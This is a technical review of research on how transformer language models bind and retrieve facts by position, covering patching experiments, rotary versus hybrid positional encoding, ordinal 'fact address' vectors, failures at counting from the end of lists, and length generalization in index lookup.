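| First group | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| Second group | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| Third group | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| Fourth group | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| The question asks what is loved by | Tim | Ann |
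| Right answer | tea | pie |

The researchers then use an interchange intervention, also called patching. At the layer just before retrieval, they replace the last token's vector in the original prompt with the corresponding vector from the second prompt.

| What the new vector contributes | What it picks out in the original prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| the rank "second" | the second group | jam |
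| the name *Ann* | Ann's group | ale |
| a pointer to *pie* | *pie* | pie |
| nothing | Tim's group, as before | tea |

The model would also answer *pie* if the vector already contained the answer instead of a pointer to it. To check this, the researchers replaced *pie* in the second prompt with *cod*, which does not occur in the original prompt. Gemma 2 2B did not answer *cod* when given the vector from the chosen layer, so that vector held only a pointer, whose target was missing from the original prompt. The model did answer *cod* when given the vector from one layer later.

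### Rank in longer lists

In Gemma 2 2B with 20 groups, the positional answer dominated when the transplanted rank was near either end of the list. For ranks in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many other answers matched none of the three predictions but came from groups close to the positional one. For example, a transplanted rank of 10 might produce the item from group 9 or 12. Eight other models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with up to 72 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

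The researchers varied the list from 3 to 20 groups. As the list grew, rank kept its influence at both ends but lost some of it in the middle. Longer lists also contain more tokens, so the researchers padded the shorter ones with filler sentences to the length of a 20-group list. The results changed little, so the number of groups mattered more than the number of tokens. But with much longer filler, of 10,000 tokens, the positional signal almost vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first group.

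The balance between the lexical and reflexive mechanisms depends on the answer's position in its group. With three items in each group, the reflexive mechanism was stronger when the answer came first, the lexical mechanism was stronger when it came last, and both contributed when it was in the middle. This pattern is expected given the causal mask.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula for the score of each group $i$:

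$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_R\}.$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select. The positional term is a bell curve around $i_P$, whose width $\sigma$ varies with the place in the list. Each of the other two terms raises the score of a single group.

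On a scale from 0 to 1, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the actual probabilities in Gemma 2 2B. A model that puts all its probability on group $i_P$ scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for an even spread over all groups. That score understates how well rank predicts the probabilities, because near misses don't raise the score of a prediction with no spread. With the bell curve but neither of the content mechanisms, similarity was between 0.69 and 0.84, so much of the improvement comes from treating rank as imprecise.

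The test also makes the mechanisms lead to different answers, whereas in an ordinary prompt they all lead to the same one. When the researchers made rank agree with one of the other mechanisms, the model consistently gave the answer that both indicated. The shares measure how often each mechanism determines the answer when they conflict, and do not show how often a model would answer correctly by rank alone.

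### The effect of positional encoding

All nine models in that study use RoPE in every layer. Many newer models treat their layers differently. Command R7B and SmolLM3 have no positional encoding in some layers, while Gemma 3 uses different rotary frequencies in local layers, which attend only to nearby tokens, and in global layers, which attend to the whole context. Enouen and Galhotra call all such models hybrids. They repeated the patching test on 13 standard RoPE models and 9 hybrids, with 20 groups per list and 29 combinations of task and question. They summarise each model by the ratio

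$$r = \frac{\text{positional}}{\text{lexical} + \text{reflexive}}.$$

The table gives the percentage of answers of each kind for six of the models.

| Model | Type | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive | Other answer | No effect | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | RoPE | 46.0 | 8.4 | 16.4 | 21.9 | 7.3 | 1.85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | RoPE | 36.0 | 16.7 | 11.4 | 33.0 | 2.7 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RoPE | 24.1 | 23.1 | 17.4 | 27.4 | 8.0 | 0.59 |
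| Command R7B | hybrid | 21.8 | 23.8 | 17.5 | 30.8 | 6.1 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 4B | hybrid | 22.4 | 23.5 | 23.7 | 28.5 | 1.9 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 4 2B | hybrid | 17.1 | 33.1 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 3.0 | 0.28 |

Every RoPE model had a higher ratio than every hybrid. Enouen and Galhotra conclude that RoPE models rely primarily on position and hybrids on content. Their claim about RoPE models is too strong. Position was the most common of the three mechanisms in all 13 RoPE models, but in 9 of them the two content mechanisms together were more common than position.

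The clean separation between the two groups also depends on excluding answers that matched no mechanism. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that these answers cluster around the positional prediction, so many of them may come from models using rank imprecisely. If all of them counted as positional, SmolLM3 would have a ratio of 1.56, higher than those of three RoPE models, including Llama 3.1 8B at 1.27. The groups would still differ on average, but they would overlap.

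Models from different companies also differ in training data and much else. For a fairer comparison, Enouen and Galhotra used three 665-million-parameter models that Qiao and colleagues had trained in the same way. The first has RoPE and full attention in every layer. In the second, every other layer attends only to the last 128 tokens. The third is like the second but has no positional encoding in its full-attention layers.

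The researchers ran the patching test on lists of objects in boxes. They also trained linear probes on the vector of each box label, at the layer where they had patched. One probe predicted the label's place in the list, from 1 to 20, and the other predicted the object in the box. All figures except $r$ are percentages.

| Design | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive | $r$ | Probe for place | Probe for object |
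|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE, full attention | 17.6 | 56.6 | 1.6 | 0.30 | 94.8 | 99.0 |
| RoPE, half the layers local | 19.4 | 46.6 | 2.1 | 0.40 | 91.6 | 98.8 |
| RoPE in local layers only | 10.0 | 68.6 | 1.4 | 0.14 | 82.7 | 99.4 |

Local attention alone did not reduce the use of rank, but removing RoPE from the global layers halved the ratio. After further training on longer texts, the ratios were 0.26, 0.27 and 0.13.

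Judging by the probes, this may be because ranks that are consistent across a long list are harder to form in the third model. Its layers with positional encoding attend only 128 tokens back, and the layers that attend to the whole list have to infer position without it. The evidence is a correlation in one model of each design, and a probe could still read the place 83% of the time in the third. Because all the facts follow one template, rank correlates with token position, and the probe may have used either. Enouen and Galhotra predict that a shorter attention window would strengthen the shift towards content, but they have not tested this.

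The third model scored 81 at returning every value stored under one key in a long text, while the first scored 35. When the models had to choose one of four keys that shared two of their four words, the third scored 57% and the first 85%. Enouen and Galhotra attribute both differences to the third model's greater reliance on content. However, the second model also did worse than the first on the similar keys, at 75%, though it used rank at least as much. In the versions trained on longer texts, about half of the second model's errors contained none of the stored values, so at least some of its decline has another cause.

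They also tested three models that mix attention with recurrent layers and found ratios between 0.59 and 0.72. In two of these models, RecurrentGemma and Granite 4.0, nearly half of the answers fitted none of the three mechanisms.

### Fact addresses

If the positional mechanism is general, the rank "second" should have the same vector in every context. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, states this as a hypothesis about the last token of the prompt. For a context $C$ and a question $q$, its residual-stream vector at some intermediate layer $\ell$ is

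$$h_\ell(C,q) = c_C + a_{p_C(q)} + \varepsilon_\ell(C,q).$$

The context offset $c_C$ is the same for every question about one context. $p_C(q)$ is the rank, in order of mention, of the fact that the question is about, and $a_1, a_2, \ldots$ are fact addresses, one for each rank and shared by all contexts. The last term is an error, which should be small. Later layers then read whatever fact the context has at address $a_{p_C(q)}$.

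When the question changes from Alice to Bob, the offset cancels and the vector changes by $a_2 - a_1$. Zhou calls the average of this change over many contexts the ordinal vector. For example, let $a_1 = (1,0)$ and $a_2 = (0,1)$, so the ordinal vector is $(-1,1)$. In a new context with offset $(5,2)$, a question about the first fact gives $(6,2)$. Adding the ordinal vector gives $(5,3)$, which is the vector for a question about the second fact.

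A first test reverses the two facts but keeps the same pair of questions. If the vector represented the person's name, the change from Alice to Bob would stay the same, with a cosine of 1 between the two versions. If it represented rank, the change would reverse, with a cosine of −1. The cosines were −0.93 in Qwen2.5 7B, −0.82 in Gemma 3 4B and −0.85 in Llama 3.1 8B.

Models appear to learn this early. In OLMo 2 7B, whose developers released versions from throughout its training, the cosine was 0.98 after 5 billion tokens and −0.61 after 42 billion. The earlier version answered about 1% of Zhou's four-fact questions correctly, so its cosine was measured before the model could do the task. The later version answered half correctly.

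### Moving an address to a new context

The main test used contexts with four facts because, with only two, any edit that stopped the model from giving the right answer would probably make it give the other one. Zhou calculated an ordinal vector for each of the twelve changes from one rank to another, then added it once to the last token's vector in contexts with new names and foods. If a list begins with Petra eating buckwheat and Freya eating amaranth, adding the "first to second" vector when the question is about Petra should make the model answer *amaranth*.

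For comparison, Zhou replaced the last token's vector with the one the model produces for the other question in the same context. The result is an upper limit on what an edit at that point can achieve. In a third test, the replacement vector came from another context, where the question was about a fact of the desired rank. The table shows how often, in percent, each edit produced the intended food.

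| Edit | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal vector | 84.1 | 53.9 | 36.2 |
| The model's own vector for the other question (ceiling) | 96.9 | 96.4 | 91.9 |
| Whole vector from another context | 80.9 | 72.0 | 51.3 |

Random vectors of the same length as the ordinal vectors produced the intended food in at most 0.01% of cases. Vectors calculated from the questions alone, or from a list of the names without any facts, did so in at most 3.9%. The ordinal vector therefore depends on the model having read the facts.

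The vectors also worked for other relations. Across six relations, including *owns* and *visited*, vectors from a different relation succeeded in 70% of cases in Qwen, 46% in Gemma and 16% in Llama, compared with 72%, 47% and 18% for vectors from the same relation. In short paragraphs with varied verbs and unrelated sentences between the facts, the rates were lower, at 44.5%, 42.4% and 14.0%.

### Facts, names and tokens

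In a simple list, the second fact contains the second name and is at a predictable distance from the question. To separate fact order from name order, Zhou used contexts in which one fact has two subjects, such as *Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear*, followed by two more facts. Carol is the third name but the subject of the second fact. The model's vector for a question about Carol should therefore be near $a_2$ if it follows the order of facts and near $a_3$ if it follows the order of names.

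Where the two orders differed, the vector was closer to the fact's address in 99.2% of cases in Qwen and 96.2% in both Gemma and Llama. Zhou then tried to move the answer to another fact. To move it from Carol's fact to the fourth, the vector is $a_4 - a_2$ if addresses follow the order of facts and $a_4 - a_3$ if they follow the order of names. Vectors chosen by fact order produced the intended food in 65.3% of cases in Qwen, 34.0% in Gemma and 12.1% in Llama. Vectors chosen by name order did so in 0.0% of cases in all three models and mostly left the original answer unchanged.

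This rules out the model counting names. But each fact in the test contains exactly one food, so a model that numbered the foods would give the same results as one that numbered the facts.

A further test separated order from token distance. Suppose a list has four facts of five tokens each, so the second fact ends ten tokens before the question. With ten tokens of filler between the third and fourth facts, the second ends 20 tokens before the question and the third ends 15 before. A vector that encodes "ten tokens back" should now select the third fact, which is closest to that distance, while one that encodes rank should still select the second.

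Zhou calculated the ordinal vectors from lists of equal-length facts and applied them to lists with added clauses or filler. Where rank and distance predicted different facts, the vectors selected the fact with the right rank more often than the fact at the right distance, by 72 percentage points in Qwen, 59 in Gemma and 28 in Llama. To encode order of mention this way, a model must convert token positions into a count of facts, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku converts them into a count of characters.

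### Crowding in longer lists

The addresses of later facts lie closer together. In lists of eight facts, the distance between the seventh and eighth addresses was 44% of the distance between the first and second in Qwen, 13% in Gemma and 25% in Llama.

Zhou shows why this should make later facts harder to reach. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in every direction, and the later layers select the fact with the nearest address. If the nearest other address is at distance $d$, the chance of selecting the right fact is at most

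$$1 - \bar\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\bar\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. At a distance of $4\sigma$ the limit is 98%, and at $2\sigma$ it is 84%.

The measurements fit this account. An address's distance from its nearest neighbour explained 82% of the variance in how often ordinal vectors reached it, after adjusting for differences between models. Success also fell as the list grew from four to eight facts, from 76% to 34% in Qwen, from 48% to 21% in Gemma and from 20% to 7% in Llama, although the ceiling stayed high.

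The models retrieved the first fact most reliably at every length, with success rates between 82% and 95% in Qwen. Rates fell towards the middle and, in eight of the nine combinations of model and length, rose again at the last fact. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a similar pattern, but with a weaker advantage for the first fact. Success may rise at the end because the last address has a neighbour on only one side, as in the rotary head for index lookup.

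The addresses give each fact's position counted from the start of the list, and do not depend on how many facts follow. When Zhou cut off the end of a list, the direction from the first address to each remaining one barely changed, with a median cosine of 0.99 to the original for all but the last remaining fact.

### Weaker transfer in Gemma and Llama

Llama's 36.2% in the transfer test is close to the one in three expected if the edit only removed the right answer and the model then picked at random from the other three foods. The random vectors do not rule this out, because they almost always left the original answer in place. The two-subject and filler tests are better evidence, since both show that Llama's answers follow the particular rank in the vector. So all three models have the ordering, but they differ in how far a shared vector can control the answer.

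Part of the shortfall comes from the assumption that the same difference works everywhere. Fact addresses explained 66% of the variation between questions in Qwen, but only 49% in Llama and 29% in Gemma, which does not fit the hypothesis that the error is small. In the same prompts, whole vectors from other contexts worked better than ordinal vectors (72.0% against 44.3% in Gemma, and 51.3% against 25.8% in Llama). The whole vectors must therefore contain information about rank that the average difference misses.

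The shared addresses also exist only in a narrow range of layers. In Gemma, the ordinal vector's success rate fell from 44.3% at layer 22 to zero at layer 23. In Llama, it was below 1% from layer 17 to layer 21, while whole vectors from other contexts still succeeded in 30% to 36% of cases.

Competition from the lexical and reflexive mechanisms may also partly explain why replacing the whole vector works better than using an ordinal vector. An ordinal vector changes the rank but leaves the original name, and any pointer to the original answer, in the last token's vector. Replacing the whole vector removes them and brings in a name and a pointer that match nothing in the new context. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that Gemma 2 2B relied on rank alone when neither mechanism had anything to match.

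Enouen and Galhotra's results for the same three models are consistent with this. The ratio of positional to content-based answers was 1.28 for Qwen, 0.59 for Llama and 0.48 for Gemma, although Enouen and Galhotra used 20 groups and Zhou's main test used four facts. Zhou also acknowledges that models use the content mechanisms in long lists.

The weaker results therefore limit the claim that models find a fact by its order of mention rather than by the name in the question. The evidence supports this claim well for Qwen2.5 7B on short lists. For Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, it shows that rank can redirect an answer, but not that these models mainly use rank to find one. The difference does not simply follow model families. In the same transfer test, Llama 3.2 3B reached 51.5%, while Qwen3 8B reached only 34.6%, with a ceiling of 74.8%.

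## Where lookup by position fails in trained transformers

Zhou's questions named a person, and the model had to work out the rank of the matching fact. A question can also state the position, as in "What is the second item from the end?" Language models often get such questions wrong, even on lists of 20 items or fewer.

### Counting from the start and from the end

Zhang and colleagues, who named this failure the position curse in May 2026, tested models on lists of 5, 10 and 20 letters or words. They specified positions by counting forward or backward from an end of the list or from another item. Each prompt began with three solved examples on other lists, which showed whether counting started at 0 or 1 and how to phrase the answer. They drew 50 lists for each condition and asked about every valid position. In the main tests, the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

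On lists of 20 items, Qwen3.5-9B found the right item 83.9% of the time when the position was counted from the start, but only 16.1% when it was counted from the end. Guessing would score 5%, and a model that could find the items at only three positions would score 15%. The 2-billion-parameter version scored 22.9% from the start and 5.8% from the end, barely better than guessing. Models from the Gemma, Llama and Ministral families also did worse from the end.

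The models had trouble finding items by position even though they could count them. When Zhang and colleagues asked how long the list was, the 9B model was right every time and the 4B model was right 96% of the time.

The models also don't seem to have counted from the wrong end, which would give a different answer for each number in the query. On ten-letter lists, Qwen3.5-4B instead returned the same few items for most backward queries, whatever the number. Its answers to forward queries mostly followed the number, with some errors.

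Queries about the distance between two items were hard too. When the prompt named two items in a list of 20 and asked how many places apart they were, Qwen3.5-9B scored 15.2%. Some other model families did better.

### Commercial models and longer lists

Zhang and colleagues found the same gap between forward and backward queries in commercial models. They tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 on lists of 20 letters and report that GPT models were close to perfect when counting from the start of the list.

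They also tested Claude Opus 4.6 on two tasks without solved examples in the prompt. When asked for the second-to-last letter of *X, V, Z, Y*, it was wrong 27% of the time. When asked to repeat the second-to-last branch of a Python statement with only two branches, it was wrong most of the time. The Python result is weaker evidence, because the two branches took up four lines and the prompt was somewhat unclear about how much to repeat.

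Forward lookup also fails on longer lists. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) tested five language models on lists of 8 to 128 letters, drawn from *a* to *h*. The models had to give the letter at a stated position, counted from zero. They were GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all with reasoning turned off. Accuracy was rescaled so that guessing scored 0 and perfect answers scored 100%, and the pass mark was 90%. The models had some success on short lists, but none passed at 128 letters, although GPT-5 did pass with reasoning turned on.

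These results fit those of Urrutia and colleagues, who found that GPT 5.4's accuracy fell steeply with list length when it had to count back from the end. Errors appear on shorter lists when models count from the end, but with enough items they also appear when models count from the start. The commercial models in these tests all date from April 2026 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

### What reasoning and fine-tuning repair

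Zhang and colleagues repeated their tests on four Qwen models, allowing up to 256 tokens of reasoning before each answer. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's accuracy rose from 63% to 94%, averaged over forward and backward queries from the ends of lists of letters. Nearly all the gain came from backward queries about the middle of the list, where the model had done worst. The 2B and 4B models did not improve on most queries and sometimes got slightly worse.

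Reasoning can help because it lets a model break the lookup into steps, such as first copying out the list with a number beside each item. Finding item 4 would then only require matching the number 4, which is content-based retrieval. Smaller models may be worse at planning or carrying out such steps, or they may have run out of tokens before they finished.

Fine-tuning helped small models more. The researchers built a training set of 70,000 examples from artificial lists, lines of code, and lists and tables from existing datasets. About 70% of the generated queries required counting backward, and about 70% required counting from another item instead of an end. The researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that are added to them. On lists of 20 letters, fine-tuning improved all four model families they tried.

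They then tested whether the improvement carried over to Python, where `xs[2]` means the third item of the list `xs` and `xs[-2]` means the second from the end. The table shows Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy in percent.

| Type of query | Example | Before | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | `xs[2]` | 93 | 99 |
| Backward | `xs[-2]` | 17 | 71 |
| Position given by a sum | `xs[1+2]` | 22 | 68 |
| Lookup after another operation | `sorted(xs)[2]` | 23 | 72 |
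| Position given by another item | `xs[xs[2]]` | 6 | 44 |
| Average | | 32.2 | 70.8 |

The original model scored 93% on forward queries, so it could already handle the notation and the answer format. It could not handle positions that it first had to work out. Fine-tuning improved this most for backward queries, but the model was still far from reliable.

The exact percentages need some caution because Zhang and colleagues report using 20 test examples per type, but no whole number of correct answers out of 20 gives 17%, so the sample must have been different. Other Qwen models also gained less. The 2B model rose from 19.2% to 31.4%, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 43.8% to 52.6%.

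Training all the weights of Qwen3.5-4B raised its Python average only to 36.2%. That run covered only a fifth of the training set and used a lower learning rate than the LoRA run, which went through the whole set once, so the results don't show that LoRA is the better method.

### Does rotary encoding make subtraction hard?

To explain the gap, Zhang and colleagues speculate that a model reading a list stores each item's rank from the start in that item's residual stream. The model could then report the list's length by reading the last item's rank, and find the third item by looking for rank 3. To find the second item from the end of a five-item list, it would first have to subtract to get rank 4.

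They argue that this subtraction is hard under RoPE because RoPE rotates only queries and keys, so position never enters the values and therefore never appears in the residual stream.

This explanation contradicts itself. If each item's rank is in the residual stream, as the account of counting and forward lookup requires, then the model has both numbers it needs to subtract.

The evidence favours the claim that models store rank. Position can be measured in the residual stream of Llama 2, which uses RoPE. It can also be measured in models with no positional encoding, because they can infer it from the causal mask. Zhou's fact addresses are also ranks counted from the start, as this explanation requires.

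Trained transformers can also subtract one stored count from another, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does to find how much room is left in a line. Zhang and colleagues cite the study of Haiku's character counts as evidence that models store positions, but the study also weakens their claim that subtraction is hard to implement. However, Haiku had many training examples to learn from, since line breaks are common in training text.

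RoPE should, if anything, make lookup from the end easier, because its scores depend on the distance back from the query. When the list comes last in the prompt, as in the one with *X, V, Z, Y*, a head could find the second-to-last letter at one fixed distance, whereas the distance to the third letter from the start changes with the list's length. If models relied on rotary distance for these queries, they should do better from the end, at least when every item is one token. Their results suggest that they mostly use rank from the start.

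The need for subtraction is a more plausible explanation than RoPE for why lookup from the end is difficult. Finding the distance between two items also requires subtracting one position from the other, and Qwen3.5-9B was about as bad at this as at lookup from the end. Reasoning, which gives a model room for extra steps, helped mainly with backward queries.

Another possible cause is that the models saw too few training examples of counting from the end. Ordinary text may refer to "the third item" far more often than to "the third item from the end". Fine-tuning with LoRA raised accuracy on backward lookup in Python from 17% to 71% without changing how the model encodes position, so RoPE cannot have been the only obstacle. Zhang and colleagues did not examine the models' internals or compare different positional encodings in otherwise identical models, so their experiments cannot separate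 these causes.

### Lists longer than those in training

Earlier work found that transformers can look up tokens by position in inputs of the lengths they were trained on, but fail to do so in longer ones. Ebrahimi, Panchal and Memisevic (2024) studied this in *Your Context Is Not an Array* using running parity. The model reads a row of bits and an end marker, then writes one digit for each bit. The digit is 1 if the number of ones up to and including that bit is odd, and 0 if it is even. For the input *1 0 1 1*, the output is *1 1 0 1*.

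To write the third digit, the model needs the third bit and the second digit. The second digit is the last token it wrote, so only the bit requires lookup by position. The model must then combine the two, which is easy to learn.

Ebrahimi and colleagues fine-tuned three pretrained models of 350 to 560 million parameters on rows of 10 to 20 bits, then tested them on rows of up to 60 bits. The models were BLOOMZ (which uses ALiBi), Pythia (RoPE) and OPT (learned position vectors). On longer rows, BLOOMZ did little better when it wrote out the running parity than when it gave only the final digit.

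In another format, each bit came immediately before the digit that depended on it. The current bit was always the last token, so the model did not have to locate it. BLOOMZ generalised perfectly to 60 bits in this format. Since the calculation had not changed, the errors in the original format must have come from failing to find the right bits.

The researchers also estimated which input tokens influenced each output by multiplying each token's vector by the gradient of the prediction. When a model reads correctly, a plot of these estimates shows two diagonal lines, one for the current bit and one for the previous digit. On a row of 40 bits, the line for the current bit was clear for the first 20 outputs. From the 21st output on, the model read from scattered, wrong bits.

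The reads go wrong at the 21st output, which suggests that the model was finding each bit by its number from the start of the row. While the model writes its output for a row of 40 bits, the bit it needs is always exactly 40 tokens back. Training rows never exceeded 20 bits, so a model that searched by distance should have failed from the first output. This is only indirect evidence, because the estimates come from gradients and the researchers did not intervene on the model's internal vectors.

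### Markers that replace positions

Ebrahimi and colleagues repaired the lookup by putting a random word before each bit and repeating the same words in the output. With fruit as the markers, the input would be

*fig 1 apple 0 plum 1 pear 1*

and the output

*fig 1 apple 1 plum 0 pear 1*.

At the second *plum*, the model can find the first *plum* and read the bit just after it. It matches content and shifts one place, as an induction head does, instead of looking up the bit by position. With these markers, BLOOMZ trained on 10 to 20 bits generalised perfectly to 60. It did about equally well whether the researchers supplied the markers in the output or the model had to write them itself. On the 40-bit row, it read the right bits nearly throughout.

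The markers might have helped in some other way, such as by giving the model extra tokens for storing intermediate results. The researchers tested this with four other kinds of marker.

| Markers | Why they cannot guide the model to the right bit |
|---|---|
| The numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on | Longer rows contain numbers that training did not cover |
| The same symbol before every bit | All the markers match |
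| Random words, but different ones in the output | None of the markers match |
| Ten colour names in a repeating cycle | Each output marker matches several bits |

All four failed on longer rows. The repeated symbol adds as many tokens as the random words do, so extra tokens are not enough. Each marker must also have a unique match. The failure of the numbers is particularly relevant to index lookup because they label each bit with its position, and position labels do not help a model that has never learned to use those particular labels.

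The model did nearly as well with a marker before every third bit as with one before every bit, but the benefit faded when markers were more than five bits apart. Apparently, it could find the nearest marker and count a few places on from it.

The researchers got similar results for addition. They trained BLOOMZ on numbers of 5 to 10 digits and tested it on numbers of up to 14 digits. They gave digits in the same column, such as the units of both numbers, the same marker to indicate which digits to add. Padding the shorter number with zeros simplified the task further.

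Markers did not help when the model started from random weights, even with twice as much training. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that pretraining on ordinary text teaches a model to read the token next to a match, and that this skill carries over to longer rows. This is plausible, since pretrained models have induction heads. But the models that started from random weights may not have trained enough. The researchers appear to have used the same learning rate as for fine-tuning, one millionth, which is very low for training from scratch. Altabaa and colleagues used a rate a thousand times higher for their small transformers.

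### Later work on the limits of training

Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that attention retrieves tokens well by content but poorly by position. Later work narrowed that conclusion by showing that small transformers can look up tokens by index and often learn to do so.

Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia (2026) proved in *Indexing* that one softmax attention layer can find a list item by its position number when the number comes after the list, and that the layer's size doesn't have to grow with the list. If the number comes first and the answer has to appear after the list, a small transformer needs two layers. In a single layer, the final token would give the listed items the same relative attention weights whatever the number was. With two layers, the first can pass the number to every item, and the second can pick out the item whose position matches it.

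In experiments, one-layer transformers that received the number before the items failed in every run with 64 items. Where the theory allowed a small solution, training usually produced one, particularly with an encoding built from powers of the position. With that encoding, models of several architectures learned the task perfectly in 158 of 160 such runs. Large language models have dozens of layers, so the need for a second layer cannot explain their errors.

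Altabaa and colleagues also trained four-layer rotary transformers on index lookup, with a separate model for each length from 8 to 256. At every length, at least one run passed the 90% mark, including lengths where much larger language models failed. But each model handled only one length, so it could count back from the number by a fixed amount, as in the rotary solution described earlier.

Lookup became much harder for the small models to learn when they had to combine it with another operation. When they had to report whether all or any of two or three given positions held a 1, they succeeded only up to lengths between 16 and 64. They did not learn to report whether the number of ones at those positions was odd.

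Altabaa and colleagues also trained each model on lists of several lengths, up to 32 tokens, and tested it on lists of up to 256. Some designs succeeded, including one with sines and cosines, but every query was for one of the first 20 positions, all of which had come up in training. The test therefore shows that a model can ignore extra tokens at the end of a list, but it doesn't show that a model can find a position it has never had to look up.

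Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, tested new positions as well, and worked out why lookup fails there. Their one-layer model represents place $j$ by the numbers $j$ and $j^2$. If the query for position $p$ is $(2p, -1)$, the score of place $j$ is

$$2pj - j^2 = p^2 - (j-p)^2,$$

which is highest at $j = p$. For $p = 3$, the first five places score 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5. The right place always leads its neighbours by 1, whatever the length of the list, whereas with a single rotary frequency the lead shrinks as the list grows.

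Training only approximates these weights, and small errors matter more at later positions. Suppose the model multiplies $p$ by 2.02 instead of 2. The score then peaks at $1.01p$. For the third token, the peak is at 3.03, so the model still reads the right position. For the 50th, it is at 50.5, a tie between positions 50 and 51, and for the 300th, it is at 303. A model trained on lists of up to 49 tokens could have this error and never give a wrong answer during training.

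Another error grows even faster. If the weight on $j^2$ is $-(1 - 0.0001p)$ instead of $-1$, the peak is off by about $0.0001p^2$, which is a quarter of a position at the 50th token and about nine positions at the 300th.

Zhu and Chiang trained 20 models to look up a bit by its position in lists of up to 51 bits, then tested them on lists of 511 bits. Average accuracy was 59.6%, against 50% for guessing. Models of the same design reached 100% when they always had to return the first bit, so length alone did not explain the low accuracy. Across 100 models trained with different maximum lengths, those with smaller errors of both kinds tended to be more accurate on longer lists.

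They then changed the score so that the error in the weight on $j^2$ could no longer grow with $p$, and accuracy at 511 bits rose to 85.1%. Because they changed only this part of the model, this is good evidence that the faster-growing error caused many of the failures. Their model has no residual connections, and they did not test the change in a deeper transformer or in a language model.

The change also makes exact solutions less rare. Zhu and Chiang calculated the share of weight settings, within fixed limits, that give the correct answer to every query on lists of length $n$. In the original model, this share shrinks in proportion to $1/n^3$, so making the list ten times as long cuts it to about a thousandth of its previous value. The share shrinks only in proportion to $1/n$ in the modified model. Training does not choose weights at random, so these shares do not directly predict accuracy.

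A different approach ensures that a longer list contains no unfamiliar position values. *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (2026) proposes drawing each token's position value at random from a continuous range during training and using the same range for longer inputs. It reports better results on tasks longer than those in training. The random markers in the parity experiments work for a similar reason, because the model learns to use labels from the whole pool instead of a fixed sequence that runs out.

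Random position values may be less useful for finding a token by its index. The third token might have the value 2.9 in one list and 7.4 in another, so the model cannot find it by matching the number 3 to a fixed position value. The model would have to count how many tokens come before the third one.
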